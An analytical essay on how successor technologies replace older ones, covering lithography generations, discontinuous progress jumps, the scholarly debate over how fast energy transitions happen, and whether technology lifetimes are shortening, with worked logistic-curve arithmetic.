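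An AI model can apply the same question to far more inventions than a historian could. But it learns from histories written after the outcome was known, and it can find a plausible missing part for almost any invention. Both would bias its answers towards "it could not have come earlier". Human researchers may have the same bias, since Marginal Revolution notes that further study of supposedly late inventions sometimes turns up a missing precursor. A list of inventions also leaves out anything that is possible today but not yet invented, and some of those waits may be very long.

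If Potter is right, much of a long wait for a successor is a wait for its precursors. The white LED fits this well, because it could not be made until usable gallium nitride was available.

### Waiting for complementary parts

A successor can work well and still have to wait for other products. *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution* (Adner and Kapoor, 2016) distinguishes a technology's performance on its own from its performance with everything else its users need. An electric car with an excellent battery is of limited use without charging stations. Electric lamps needed more efficient power stations before they could use less fuel than gas mantles.

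The old technology may also keep improving in the meantime. Adner and Kapoor therefore expect a successor to win fastest when it needs no new complementary products and the old technology has little room to improve. If the old technology has little room to improve but the successor's complements are missing, they expect the old technology to keep its lead for years and then lose it quickly.

They tested these ideas on lithography tools, the machines that print circuits onto silicon. The smallest feature that a tool can print is

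smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture depends mainly on the lens. The factor k₁ depends on two complementary products: the mask, which carries the circuit pattern, and the resist, a light-sensitive coating on the silicon. Manufacturers launched ten new generations of tools between 1972 and 2009. From its first sale, each could print smaller features than the dominant older tool, so it had already passed the crossover on this metric. The table shows how many years each then took to outsell that older tool.

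| | Old tool improved little afterwards | Old tool improved a lot afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| New tool could use existing kinds of mask and resist | 2, 2, 4 and 5 years | 7 years |
| New tool needed major advances in masks or resists | Two tools that never did | 11 years, 11 years and one that never did |

One of the 11-year waits began in 1988, when tools using light with a wavelength of 248 nanometres went on sale. Existing resists could not absorb enough energy at that wavelength, so chemists had to develop a new kind. The number of conference papers on the problem peaked in 1994, and sales took off as that number fell. Meanwhile, an improved mask allowed the older tools to print features of 350 nanometres instead of 500, which raised the standard the new tools had to beat.

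The results in the right-hand column are partly circular. Adner and Kapoor judge how much room for improvement an old tool had by how much it improved after the new one went on sale, and a slow successor gives the old tool more years to improve. They acknowledge that they measured actual rather than potential improvement. The evidence on masks and resists is stronger because they based it on technical articles published no later than five years after each launch and checked it with industry experts.

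Most of these generations would not count as new paradigms by Sood and Tellis's rule, since eight of the ten used visible or ultraviolet light to print circuits. The other two used electron beams and X-rays, and neither became dominant. An electron beam has to draw the pattern directly, which could take ten hours for a single wafer. X-ray tools went on sale in 1978, but chip makers did not begin mass production at a similar wavelength, using extreme ultraviolet light, until around 2019.

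### Whether a successor resumes the old trend or jumps ahead

Many successors, including white LEDs and steam turbines, start below the old technology and pass it without a sudden jump in the best available performance. The fluorescent tube, by contrast, entered the market ahead of the old trend. If filament bulbs had kept improving after 1920 at their earlier rate, they would have reached about 23 lumens per watt by 1938. The first fluorescent tubes, which arrived that year after an 18-year pause in improvement, gave about 35, a level the old trend would have reached roughly ten years later.

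AI Impacts measures jumps in the same way, by the number of years of earlier progress they are worth:

size of jump in years = (new value − value predicted by the old trend) ÷ yearly gain on the old trend

The number of years by which a new technology is ahead of the old trend depends on whether that trend is treated as linear or exponential. An exponential trend is calculated from the logarithms of the values. The record speed for ships crossing the Atlantic rose from 8 knots in 1838 to about 26 in 1909, or roughly 0.25 knots a year. At that rate it would have reached about 28.5 knots by 1919, when the first non-stop Atlantic flight averaged 106 knots. The aircraft was therefore about 300 years ahead of the linear trend, but only about 75 years ahead of an exponential trend through the same two ship records.

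Across 37 technological trends (38 by another count in the same post), Grace reports ten events that clearly put a metric more than a century ahead of its old trend, and another five that clearly put one 10 to 100 years ahead. Jumps are probably rarer in other trends, because AI Impacts looked for trends likely to contain them and offered rewards for suggestions. The ten events also overlap in subject, with four of them (a flight, the first intercontinental missile and two telegraph cables) coming from three measures of speed across the Atlantic.

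Of the ten, only the telegraph, the aeroplane, the long-range missile, nuclear weapons and a new class of superconductors involved a new working principle. The others (the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the George Washington Bridge and a German long-range gun from the First World War) were mostly much larger versions of things that already existed. The sizes of these jumps also depend on the assumed trend. Grace puts the *Great Eastern* about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of an accelerating curve that fits the earlier ships better.

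A jump can also come from a successor that has been improving steadily since before it could compete. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aircraft could fly at about 30 mph, close to the average speed of the fastest liner in 1909, so it would have been only about six years ahead of ships if it could have crossed the Atlantic. Aircraft had to improve their range for another 16 years before one could cross nonstop, and by then they were several times faster than ships. Someone could have seen the jump coming by following the speed and range of aircraft, but not by following Atlantic crossings alone.

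The size of an advance also depends on the metric. The first Atlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, took 16 hours to send a 98-word message. That was much faster than a ship for short messages, but slower for anything longer than about 1,400 words. The cable failed after about a month, and the next working one came eight years later. The first nuclear weapons were more than 2,000 times as powerful for their weight as earlier explosives, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

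The change in the rate of progress is often larger than the initial jump. Grace counts 15 trends whose pace changed sharply at least once. In 14 of them, at least one such change coincided with a jump, though she describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. Craig Breedlove's first jet car was only 3% faster than John Cobb's 1947 record, but the land speed record then rose by almost half in two years. The first ceramic superconductor, in 1986, was not far above the old trend, and the large rise came the following year.

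## How long takeovers last: the debate over energy transitions

A technology that performs better than the old one can still need decades to replace it. Electric light needed about 25 years to take over most American lighting, and steam needed about 50 to replace sail on the British shipping register. Researchers have debated the length of takeovers most fully for energy, because governments want to know how quickly the world could stop burning fossil fuels. Their estimates range from one year to more than two centuries, largely because they study different markets and choose different market shares to mark the start and end of a takeover.

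### The arithmetic of a takeover

Researchers usually describe a takeover with a logistic curve, a symmetrical S-curve. It assumes that a new technology gains share at a rate proportional both to the share it has and to the share it has yet to win:

rate of change of f = k × f × (1 − f)

Here f is the new technology's share and k sets the speed. Solving the equation gives

ln(f ÷ (1 − f)) = k × (t − t₀)

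where t₀ is the year in which the share reaches 50%. At a share of 10%, f ÷ (1 − f) is 1/9. At 90% it is 9, which is 81 times as large. The turnover time, from 10% to 90%, is therefore

Δt = ln 81 ÷ k ≈ 4.39 ÷ k

The formula also converts one pair of thresholds into another.

| Interval | Length as a multiple of Δt |
|---|---|
| 10% to 90% | 1 |
| 1% to 99% | 2.09 |
| 1% to 50% | 1.05 |
| 1% to 25% | 0.80 |
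| 10% to 50% | 0.50 |
| 10% to 25% | 0.25 |

In 1970 the American researchers J. C. Fisher and R. H. Pry proposed that once a new technology has won a few per cent of a market, it will follow this curve to completion. Their examples included ways of making steel, turpentine and paint. *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model* (Marchetti and Nakicenovic, 1979) applied the idea to wood, coal, oil, gas and nuclear power, treating them as technologies competing for one market.

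Five competing energy sources cannot all follow logistic curves at once, because their shares must add up to 100%. Marchetti and Nakicenovic therefore modeled new sources as rising and old ones as declining logistically, and assigned the remaining share to the oldest source still gaining share. They tested this model on about 300 cases, from power stations in a single country to the whole world's energy use, and found a close fit throughout. A new source took about 100 years to go from 1% to 50% of the world's energy.

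Their forecasts were less accurate than their fits to past data. They correctly expected gas to become important, and their cautious assumption that nuclear power would supply 6% of the world's energy in 2000 was about right. But they expected coal use to end fairly quickly, and in 2022 the world mined more than twice as much coal as in 1979. They also forecast that solar power would remain negligible for 50 years, until about 2029.

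### Smil's case for slow transitions

The Canadian geographer Vaclav Smil is the best-known advocate of the slow view. In *Halfway Between Kyoto and 2050* (Smil, 2024), he points out that coal overtook wood as a source of the world's energy only in 1900. Natural gas took about 130 years from its first commercial use to supply a quarter of the world's fossil energy. Nearly three billion people still rely on wood, charcoal, straw or dung, mainly for cooking, so even the move away from traditional fuels is unfinished.

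Smil argues that energy transitions are slow because a new energy source needs far more than a new device. Coal needed mines, railways and steam engines, and oil needed wells, refineries, pipelines and engines of its own. Replacing fossil fuels would now mean replacing more than 4 terawatts of coal and gas power stations, nearly 1.5 billion combustion engines and over half a billion gas furnaces. He rejects comparisons with the rapid spread of mobile phones because a phone network is only a small part of what an energy system has to support.

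His longest figures also depend on when he starts counting. Sovacool (2016), in *The history and politics of energy transitions*, cites his estimate that coal took 129 years to reach a quarter of American energy use. Coal took 103 years to reach 5%, then 26 years to rise from 5% to 25%. On a logistic curve, that 26-year rise implies a turnover time of about 62 years. Oil took about 80 years to reach a quarter, but its share rose from 2.4% to 24% between 1900 and 1925, which implies a turnover time of about 43 years. Both turnover times are still long, but much shorter than the original figures suggest.

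An energy source's measured share also depends on how analysts count electricity. They can count a kilowatt-hour of solar electricity as the 3.6 megajoules it contains or as the roughly 9.5 megajoules of fuel that a power station would have burned to produce it, since power stations lose most of their fuel's energy as heat. *Energy Transitions* (Smil, 2020) puts fossil fuels' share of the world's energy in 2018 at 90.5%, 85% or about 80%, depending on the conversion and on whether traditional fuels are included.

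### Ten fast cases

Benjamin Sovacool, an energy policy researcher, challenged this view in *How long will it take?* (*Energy Research & Social Science*, 2016). He accepted that many transitions had taken decades or centuries, but collected ten that had not. He counted the years each took to go from 1% to 25% of its market. The ten transitions affected almost a billion people, although more than four fifths of them were reached by just two cooking-stove programmes, one in China and one in Indonesia.

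The table compares his figures with turnover times calculated from the shares he reports for each case. These calculations assume a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, so they are rough.

| Case | Years from 1% to 25%, by his count | Shares he reports | Implied turnover time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient controls for office lighting, Sweden | 7 | 10% (1996) to almost 70% (2000) | 6 years |
| Improved cooking stoves, China | 8 | Under 1% (1982) to over 80% (1998) | 12 years |
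| Gas cooking stoves, Indonesia | 3 | About 5% to 67% of households (2007–2009) | 2 to 4 years |
| Flex-fuel cars, Brazil | 1 | 17% (2004) to 90% (2009) of new cars | 6 years, for sales |
| Air conditioning, United States | 16 | 12% (1960) to 36% (1970) of households | 31 years |
| Oil, Kuwait | 2 | 25% (1947) to over 90% (1950) | 4 years |
| Natural gas, Netherlands | 10 | 5% (end of 1965) to 50% (1971) | 8 to 9 years |
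| Nuclear electricity, France | 11 | 10% (1978) to almost 40% (1982) | 10 years |
| Combined heat and power, Denmark | 3 | Trivial (1970) to 61% of electricity (2010) | Not enough data |
| End of coal power, Ontario | 11 | 25% (2003) to 3% (2011) | 15 years |

The Danish case is a doubtful example of a fast transition. By Sovacool's own account, combined heat and power plants, which sell the heat that ordinary power stations waste, took up to 40 years to supply 61% of Danish electricity. The change that took only five years, from 1976 to 1981, was a switch from oil to coal as the main fuel for power stations.

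Gas reached half of Dutch energy supply in 1971 but supplied only 45% in 2010. Because its share stopped far short of 90%, its early growth is weak evidence of how long a complete takeover would have taken.

### Did the 25% threshold halve the times?

Grubler and colleagues replied that Sovacool had made his cases look twice as fast by measuring only to 25%, while the historical studies he cited measured to 50%. They doubled his figures, leaving out Brazil and Kuwait, and got turnover times of 6 to 32 years. They compared these with 47 to 69 years for twentieth-century transitions in Western Europe.

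Stopping at 25% instead of 50% does halve the time if counting starts at 10%. If it starts at 1%, stopping early removes only about a quarter, because the logistic curve reaches 25% in 76% of the time it takes to reach 50%. Sovacool's table counts from 1%, as Grubler and colleagues acknowledge later in the same reply. Correcting a measurement from 1% to 25% means multiplying it by about 1.26, which turns 3 to 16 years into roughly 4 to 20, so the fast cases were faster than the reply implied.

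Neither correction works for every case, because Sovacool did not apply his thresholds consistently. In Indonesia, about 5% of households had gas stoves at the start of his three-year period, and the share passed 25% well before the end. He starts counting for American air conditioning in 1947, when manufacturers sold 43,000 window units, far fewer than one for every hundred homes. Doubling his 16 years for air conditioning happens to give about the right turnover time, but doubling his figure for French nuclear power gives 22 years instead of about ten.

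### What the fast cases leave out

Grubler and colleagues' other objections are stronger. The Brazilian figure of one year measures sales of flex-fuel cars, which can run on petrol, ethanol or any mixture of the two. These cars made up 90% of new cars in 2009 but only 40% of registered cars in 2010, and ethanol supplied 18% of the energy used in road transport. A researcher could therefore call the transition almost complete, less than half complete or barely begun.

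Most of the cases were also in countries that adopted a technology after others had developed it. France built its reactors from an American design, for example, and Denmark already had pipes carrying hot water from oil-burning plants to homes. In 13 energy technologies that Grubler and colleagues examined, growth took the most time in the first markets and the least in the last. Late adopters also often adopt less. In *Time for a Change*, Grübler (1996) reported almost 600 cars per thousand people in the United States, where rapid adoption began around 1910, and about 300 in Japan, where it began in the 1950s.

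Small markets can also change faster. Kuwait had about 280,000 people when it switched to oil, and it had just begun to exploit one of the world's largest oilfields. This objection applies less to China's stove programme, which reached more than half a billion people. But cooking was a small part of Chinese energy use, and Sovacool told The Real News Network that the programme had little effect on the national total.

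Starting the count at 1% also omits much of the slow formative phase. Sovacool himself shows that Brazil's flex-fuel transition took one year if counted from the start of the national programme, more than 20 years from the invention of a flex-fuel car, and more than 80 from the first Brazilian engine that could burn ethanol. He starts his count for air conditioning 45 years after Willis Carrier invented the modern version in 1902.

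A list of successes also leaves out programmes that failed. Grubler and colleagues note that India ran many programmes to change household fuels but had no transition as fast as China's or Indonesia's. The ten cases show that rapid takeovers can happen, but not how often attempts succeed.

The buyer's costs and benefits explain much of the variation in how long takeovers last. Grubler and colleagues cite two older studies of industrial innovations, with 12 and 22 cases, in which turnover times ranged from two years for the tin can in American brewing to 52 years for an electric humidity meter in British weaving. The size of the investment, its expected profit and the industry accounted for most of the difference. Indonesia's programme fits this pattern because the government gave households their first stove and gas cylinder and cut the subsidy for kerosene.

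### From one locomotive to a whole transport system

Grubler and colleagues argue that takeovers also take longer when more parts of a system have to change. Their main evidence is a comparison of transport in the United States and the Soviet Union, which had very different economies but similar turnover times.

| What changed | United States: midpoint and Δt | Soviet Union: midpoint and Δt |
|---|---|---|
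| Diesel and electric locomotives replaced steam | 1950, 12 years | 1960, 13 years |
| Existing railways improved (treated wooden sleepers in the US, electrification in the USSR) | 1923, 26 years | 1965, 27 years |
| The railway network grew | 1858, 54 years | 1890, 37 years; then 1949, 44 years |
| All transport infrastructure grew | 1950, 80 years | 1980, 80 years |

Railways could replace old locomotives as they wore out because new ones could use the existing track, stations and staff, whereas a new railway needed land, bridges and towns willing to pay for it. This difference makes the order of the table plausible, but the rows do not all measure the same thing. The locomotive row measures the new locomotives' share of freight traffic. The bottom two rows measure growth in length towards an estimated maximum, and a network can grow without displacing anything.

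The 80-year figures are also long partly because they add together several waves of growth that started at different times, which produces a longer wave even if none of them was slow. Grübler gives turnover times of 31 years for American canals, 55 for railways and 64 for surfaced roads, and their growth was spaced about half a century apart. The Soviet figure is also partly a projection, since a midpoint of 1980 and a turnover time of 80 years put the 90% mark in 2020, almost three decades after the Soviet Union dissolved.

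Grübler collected 265 cases of technical, economic and social change in the United States. Their turnover times averaged 41 years, with a standard deviation of 42, and most often fell between 15 and 30 years. Most of Sovacool's cases are faster than this 15-to-30-year range. Grübler's collection includes very slow changes, such as the spread of literacy, and few short-lived fashions, so its average is probably too high for individual products.

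### Can governments speed up a takeover?

The journal published several other replies. One of them, Fouquet's *Historical energy transitions* (2016), found that the fastest transition within a single sector in his data took 30 years, and that transitions across a whole economy took much longer. The think tank Chatham House cites his estimate that British homes took more than 200 years to move from wood to coal for heating. Fouquet found that the speed varied because cheaper energy services encouraged people to switch, sources with valuable new qualities could find buyers while still expensive, and established industries could delay the change by resisting it.

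Kern and Rogge argue in *The pace of governed energy transitions* (2016) that history is only a partial guide, because nobody deliberately managed most past transitions. Governments and many other organisations are now trying to manage one, and Kern and Rogge saw the 2015 Paris climate agreement as a sign of the political will to succeed. Sovacool's cases give this argument some support. He told The Real News Network that strong government intervention had driven all of them except American air conditioning, although his paper describes Kuwait's move to oil as almost entirely market-driven.

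Political will can also weaken, as it did when the United States left the Paris agreement for the second time in January 2026. Grubler and colleagues had already objected that "political will" is a poor substitute for understanding what makes people and firms switch.

Bromley (2016), in *Extraordinary interventions*, looked for a way to cut emissions rapidly and deeply, and his references include material on tank production in the Second World War. Wartime factories show that governments can expand production very quickly, but an army buys its own tanks, whereas an energy transition depends on millions of households and firms. Grubler and colleagues objected that Bromley had argued only that technical solutions exist, without explaining how or how quickly they would reach the market.

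Sovacool and Geels (2016) answered the critics in *Further reflections on the temporality of energy transitions*. They distinguished between the speeds of different parts of an energy system and between local, national and global changes. They also recommended studying the period when falling costs or better technology make adoption accelerate. Their position was now closer to that of Grubler and colleagues, who had agreed that single technologies and particular places can change quickly. Sovacool also expected the global transition to take decades.

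### Replacement or addition

The French historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz questions whether energy transitions have happened at all. In *More and More and More* (2024), he argues that new energy sources were added to old ones and often increased the demand for them. British coal mines around 1900 used more timber to hold up their tunnels than Britain had burned as firewood in the mid-1700s. Oil likewise increased demand for coal, which steelmakers needed to make the steel for wells, pipelines and cars. Fressoz argues that substitution curves such as Marchetti's give a false impression of transition because they show market share, and a fuel can lose share while people burn more of it.

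The record of fossil fuels fits Smil's argument. He estimates that their share of the world's energy fell from nearly 86% in 1997 to about 82% in 2022, while their total use rose by 55% between 1997 and 2023. Sovacool similarly concluded in 2016 that in most energy transitions, new sources add to the old ones without fully replacing them.

The logistic curve shows when addition turns into replacement. As a new technology spreads, the old one's share falls at a yearly rate of k × f. If the total market grows at a rate g, use of the old technology keeps rising until

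f = g ÷ k

If total demand grows by 2% a year and the turnover time is 100 years, use of the old technology rises until the new one has about 46% of the market. With a turnover time of 20 years, it peaks when the new technology has about 9%. A slow transition can therefore look like pure addition for generations. The formula leaves out Fressoz's point that the new source may itself increase demand for the old one, which would delay the peak further.

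Some technologies have clearly disappeared from their old uses. Diesel and electric locomotives replaced steam locomotives, American canals declined rapidly once railways competed with them, and Ontario stopped generating electricity from coal in 2014. Fressoz's argument is strongest for raw materials and fuels at the global scale. A country that stops burning coal can still import steel made with it, and other countries can burn the coal it no longer uses.

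### Solar power and electric cars

Solar power supplied about 1% of the world's electricity in 2015, 7% in 2024 and almost 9% in 2025. This implies a turnover time of about 20 years, much less than the century that Marchetti and Nakicenovic found for new energy sources. If the share stayed on the same curve, it would reach 50% around 2036. But solar power may level off much sooner, as gas did in the Netherlands, because panels produce nothing at night and storage adds to the cost.

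Two earlier predictions about when a new energy source's growth slows have so far been wrong for solar power. Marchetti and Nakicenovic warned that a new source often grows quickly while outside money supports it, then slows at 2% or 3% of its market. Solar power passed 3% of the world's electricity around 2020, and its growth then sped up. Grubler and colleagues cite a rule from 2009 that new energy technologies grow by about 26% a year until they supply about 1% of the world's energy, then slow. Solar power passed 1% around 2023, but its output still grew by about 30% in 2025.

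Smil's side of the argument looks stronger for energy as a whole than for electricity alone. Solar power supplied less than 2% of the world's energy in 2025 if analysts count only the electricity, or about 4% if they count the fuel a power station would have needed to generate the same amount. Most ships, aircraft, furnaces and cement works cannot easily switch to electricity. The forecast that solar power would be negligible until 2029 has therefore failed for electricity but is only starting to fail for energy as a whole.

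Solar power may also be close to the point where it starts replacing other sources instead of adding to them. With electricity demand growing by about 3% a year and a turnover time of 20 years, the formula implies that generation from other sources peaks when solar's share reaches about 14%. Wind power is growing too, so fossil-fuelled generation could peak earlier. In 2025 it hardly changed worldwide, and coal-fired generation fell in both China and India, which had not happened in the same year since the early 1970s. One year is too short to establish a decline, and the world's total coal use was still at or near its record.

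Electric cars, including plug-in hybrids, rose from about 4% of new cars worldwide in 2020 to about a quarter in 2025, which implies a turnover time of about 11 years for sales. Their share of all cars on the road lags behind. Smil put it at about 2% at the end of 2022, and it was roughly 5% by the end of 2025. These shares imply a turnover time of about 14 years, close to the 12 years in which cars replaced horses on American roads. But this estimate is based on only three years of data, and cars now often last longer than the 10 to 12 years that Grübler gives for the working lives of horses and early cars.

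The mix of cars on the road can change much more slowly than the mix of new cars sold. In Norway, battery-electric cars made up about 96% of new cars in 2025 but only about a third of the cars on the road. Norway is small and rich, so its example alone would be open to the same objection as Kuwait's. But sales also shifted quickly in China, the world's largest car market, where electric cars rose from about 6% of sales in 2020 to more than half in 2025.

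These gains still depend partly on policy. The United States ended its federal tax credit of up to $7,500 for new electric cars in September 2025, and in January 2026 China began charging half its usual purchase tax on cars that had been exempt. Electric cars can use the existing roads and electricity grid, which places them near the fast end of Grübler and colleagues' railway table, but they still need many more chargers. In 1996 Grübler expected the main clean technologies then in view to become widespread only after 2050, because their supply networks would take a long time to build. Electric cars are now well ahead of that timetable in new sales, though not yet in the world's fleet.

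## Whether paradigm lifetimes are getting shorter

Solar panels and electric cars are spreading faster than coal and oil did, which fits a common belief that technologies now come and go more quickly. That belief combines three claims: inventions reach the market sooner, people adopt them faster, and each paradigm runs out of improvements sooner. Any of these could be true without the others. There is fairly good evidence that adoption is faster, weak evidence that inventions reach the market sooner, and almost none that paradigms run out of improvements sooner.

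### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001) put forward the strongest version of this belief in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He argued that technology speeds up its own progress because engineers use the tools from one stage to build the next. For example, they designed the first computers with pencil and paper, and now use computers to design new ones. He also argued that people spend more on a technology as it becomes more useful. In his account, each paradigm follows an S-curve until it exhausts its potential, and then another replaces it. He thought the time these shifts took was halving about every decade. He estimated that the twentieth century contained about 25 years of progress at the pace of 2001, and that the twenty-first would contain about 20,000.

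Kurzweil's main historical evidence was a sequence of major events. The first steps of life took billions of years, and the new animal forms of the Cambrian period took tens of millions. Sharp edges, fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years. By AD 1000 a paradigm shift took a century or two, and by 2001, when the World Wide Web was about ten years old, it took a few years. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he plotted events like these on logarithmic axes, with how long ago each event happened on the horizontal axis and the time until the next one on the vertical axis. The points lie close to a straight line that falls towards the present.

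The way people choose events can produce that line by itself. Suppose a historian picks events from 3,000, 1,000, 300, 100, 30 and 10 years ago. The gaps between them are 2,000, 700, 200, 70 and 20 years. Each gap is about two thirds of the age of the event that starts it, so the points form a straight line on Kurzweil's chart. People tend to pick events this way because they know the recent past in more detail. Kurzweil counts the wheel as one step in a span of tens of thousands of years, but he also gives the Web its own step, although it is one use of the Internet. A similar list made in 1900 might have ended with the telephone, the electric lamp and the car, and its gaps would have shrunk towards 1900.

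Kurzweil also charted fifteen lists, most of them by other people, but modern authors compiled them all. Technology changes faster now than in the Stone Age by any count, but a chart like this can't show whether the gaps shrank during the last hundred years, the period that matters most for forecasting.

Kurzweil's own figures also conflict with a steady halving every decade. If a shift took 150 years around AD 1000 and three years in 2001, the time halved between five and six times in a thousand years, or about once every 180 years on average. He allowed for this by saying that the acceleration was itself accelerating. The ten-year halving time therefore applies only to the recent past, where the result depends most on which events are chosen.

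He also mixed different durations. In remarks published by Edge, he measured the shift to the printing press by the century or so that people took to adopt it, not by how long printing kept improving. The economist Barkley Rosser also objected, in a comment on Econlib (2005), that even if the rate of innovation doubles, productivity may not grow twice as fast, because research may have diminishing returns.

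Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, but chip makers were still fitting more silicon transistors onto each chip in 2022. He also wrote that computing speed per dollar was doubling every year and that this growth would speed up. For AI chips, performance per dollar has doubled only about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s.

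### How unfinished cases create a false trend

Even with a fair list of technologies, recent lifetimes can look shorter than they are. Suppose five new paradigms start at the beginning of every decade and last 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 years, so the true average is always 30 years. In 2026 an analyst averages the lifetimes for each starting year, but includes only the paradigms that have ended.

| Starting year | Lifetimes that had ended by 2026 | Average of these | Share of all five that ended within 10 years |
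|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 30 years | 1 in 5 |
| 1980 | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 25 years | 1 in 5 |
| 1990 | 10, 20, 30 | 20 years | 1 in 5 |
| 2000 | 10, 20 | 15 years | 1 in 5 |
| 2010 | 10 | 10 years | 1 in 5 |

The average lifetime seems to fall by five years per decade, although actual lifetimes have not changed. Statisticians call such a sample truncated because it omits paradigms that have not yet ended. A censored sample would include them, with their lengths so far recorded as minimums.

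One way to avoid the problem is to compare all the groups over a period they have all completed, as in the last column of the table. Another is to keep the unfinished cases and use the Kaplan–Meier method. A third is to group paradigms by the year they ended. Those that ended in 2020 started in 1970, 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, so they lasted 30 years on average. This third method works only if the records go back far enough to include the start of the longest-lasting paradigms.

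Leaving out unfinished cases can only make recent lifetimes look shorter, so a study that does this is more convincing if it finds no shortening than if it finds some.

### Gestation time

Sood and Tellis found that gestation time averaged 25 years before 1970 and 7.8 years afterwards, but they studied only 14 technologies. Their overall average of 15.1 years implies that about six were in the earlier group and eight in the later one, so one or two unusual cases could change either group's average a lot.

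Their sample is also truncated, since it contains only technologies that had reached the market by the early 2000s. A technology demonstrated in 1990 but still in the laboratory in 2005 could not be included. The resulting bias is larger if they divided the technologies by date of demonstration than if they used date of first sale.

They also found that the intervals between new technologies became shorter over time, with the date accounting for about a quarter of the variation (R² = 0.27). But fourteen technologies in four markets give only ten intervals within markets, and with so few, a trend this strong would appear by chance about one time in eight.

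Intervals between technologies also have a truncation problem, because the latest interval is always unfinished. New technologies began setting Atlantic speed records in 1838, 1872, 1907, 1919, 1958 and 1973. No other has done so in the 53 years since 1973, which is longer than any of the completed intervals of 34, 35, 12, 39 and 15 years. Counting only the completed intervals might suggest that successors were arriving sooner.

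Gestation times in lighting have not clearly become shorter. Gas lighting took 20 years, far longer than the carbon filament or the fluorescent tube, but the white LED's gestation time depends on which of two possible starting dates is used. Those dates are 31 years apart, a gap larger than the drop Sood and Tellis found.

### Adoption

The evidence for faster adoption is better, mainly because it covers far more cases. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2008) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. They estimated each country's adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in that country. The average was 47 years, or 45 in the journal version (Comin and Hobijn, 2010).

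Comin and Hobijn inferred the arrival dates from how use of each technology grew in each country. In their model, use grows quickly soon after a technology arrives and then more slowly, so a country where use is still growing quickly must have started recently. For steam and motor ships, this gives arrival dates of 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. They used 836 of their 1,278 estimates and dropped the rest as imprecise or implausible, for example because a technology seemed to arrive more than ten years before its invention.

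A technology invented ten years later arrived 4.3 years sooner on average, and the trend was almost the same before and after 1950. This trend is close to the false trend of five years per decade in the invented example, so its size alone is weak evidence of a real trend. The data end in 2003, and the analysis includes only combinations of country and technology with more than ten yearly observations, so a country had to adopt a technology by about 1993 to be included for that technology.

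*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), written for the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended this work to 31 technologies in 139 countries. It used the same dataset for the older technologies, and its results suggest where the 1993 limit matters.

| Technology | Invented | Longest lag possible with the 1993 limit | Average lag | Lag that 90% of countries did not exceed |
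|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 1885 | 108 years | 39 years | 66 years |
| Oxygen steelmaking | 1950 | 43 years | 14 years | 24 years |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 20 years | 14 years | 19 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 20 years | 14 years | 17 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 10 years | 6 years | 9 years |

For phones, computers and the Internet, the longer lags come very close to the limit, so the data probably leave out many slower countries. The limit affects the older technologies much less, and their lags also became shorter. The average lag was 119 years for steam and motor ships (dated from 1788), about 76 for railways (1825), 51 for the telephone (1876) and 14 for oxygen steelmaking (1950). Truncation does not easily explain this part of the trend. Comin and Hobijn add that data for the older technologies are often missing for poor countries, which tended to adopt them slowly. The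 missing data make the old lags look too short, so the real shortening may have been larger.

The change has still been much slower than Kurzweil's halving every decade. Fink and colleagues find that lags fall by about 1.1% for each later year of invention, so they halve about every 62 years. The halving time is about 57 years in developing economies and 102 in advanced ones.

For inventions since 1990, the estimated lags halve about every 12 years, which is close to Kurzweil's figure. But this estimate comes from only three technologies, the 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks, with average lags of eight, seven and two years. These are successive versions of one system, and each new one could reuse many of the old masts and already had customers. The data also end in 2023, so they could not include a 4G lag longer than 14 years.

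Some recent technologies spread slowly. Fink and colleagues give an average lag of 56 years for solar power, counted from the 1954 silicon cell, and 37 years for electric cars, counted from a 1973 General Motors prototype. Electric cars set land speed records in 1899, and counting from then would make their lag about 110 years.

*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito) found that differences between countries in their use of a technology shrank three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for earlier ones. *New Product Diffusion Acceleration* (Van den Bulte, 2000) examined American consumers' adoption of 31 electrical household products between 1923 and 1996. Van den Bulte considered the earlier evidence scant and its methods weak, but he also found that products were spreading faster over time.

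He measured speed by the slope of a logistic curve, which let him include products that were still spreading. This avoids the simplest form of the truncation problem, but an analyst who sees only a product's early years may underestimate how many people will eventually buy it, which makes its growth look faster than it is.

Adoption can be fast when people already own the necessary equipment. Fink and colleagues report that ChatGPT had roughly 500 million unique users a month by mid-2023, less than a year after its release. Its users already had phones or computers and an Internet connection, whereas people could not travel by rail until railways had been built.

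### Fast-gain periods

Faster adoption does not mean that a paradigm stops improving sooner. If anything, a larger market gives companies more reason to keep improving it. The closest direct test looked at products, not paradigms. According to INFORMS's *PC Product Lives Getting Shorter?* (1998), the marketing scientist Barry Bayus found that neither desktop computer models nor the technologies in them had become shorter-lived. He thought many people believed otherwise partly because each observer defined a product's life differently.

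Truncation probably matters little here, because most computer models leave the market within a few years, and any bias would have worked against his finding. However, all these computers used microprocessors, so the models and their parts changed many times within one paradigm. His result is good evidence against the claim that companies were replacing products ever faster, but it can't show how long paradigms last.

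Kurzweil's argument implies shorter lifetimes only if each new paradigm has about as much room to improve as the last one. If performance grows exponentially,

fast-gain period = ln(final performance ÷ initial performance) ÷ yearly rate

A faster rate of improvement shortens a technology's period of fast gains, but more room for improvement lengthens it. Filament lamps became about 4.5 times as efficient in 40 years, or just over two doublings. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 25 times in 51 years. Transistor counts doubled about nine times as often as lamp efficiency did, yet their fast gains lasted longer because they had room for over 11 times as many doublings. Efficiency and transistor counts are different kinds of metric, so these ratios are only illustrative.

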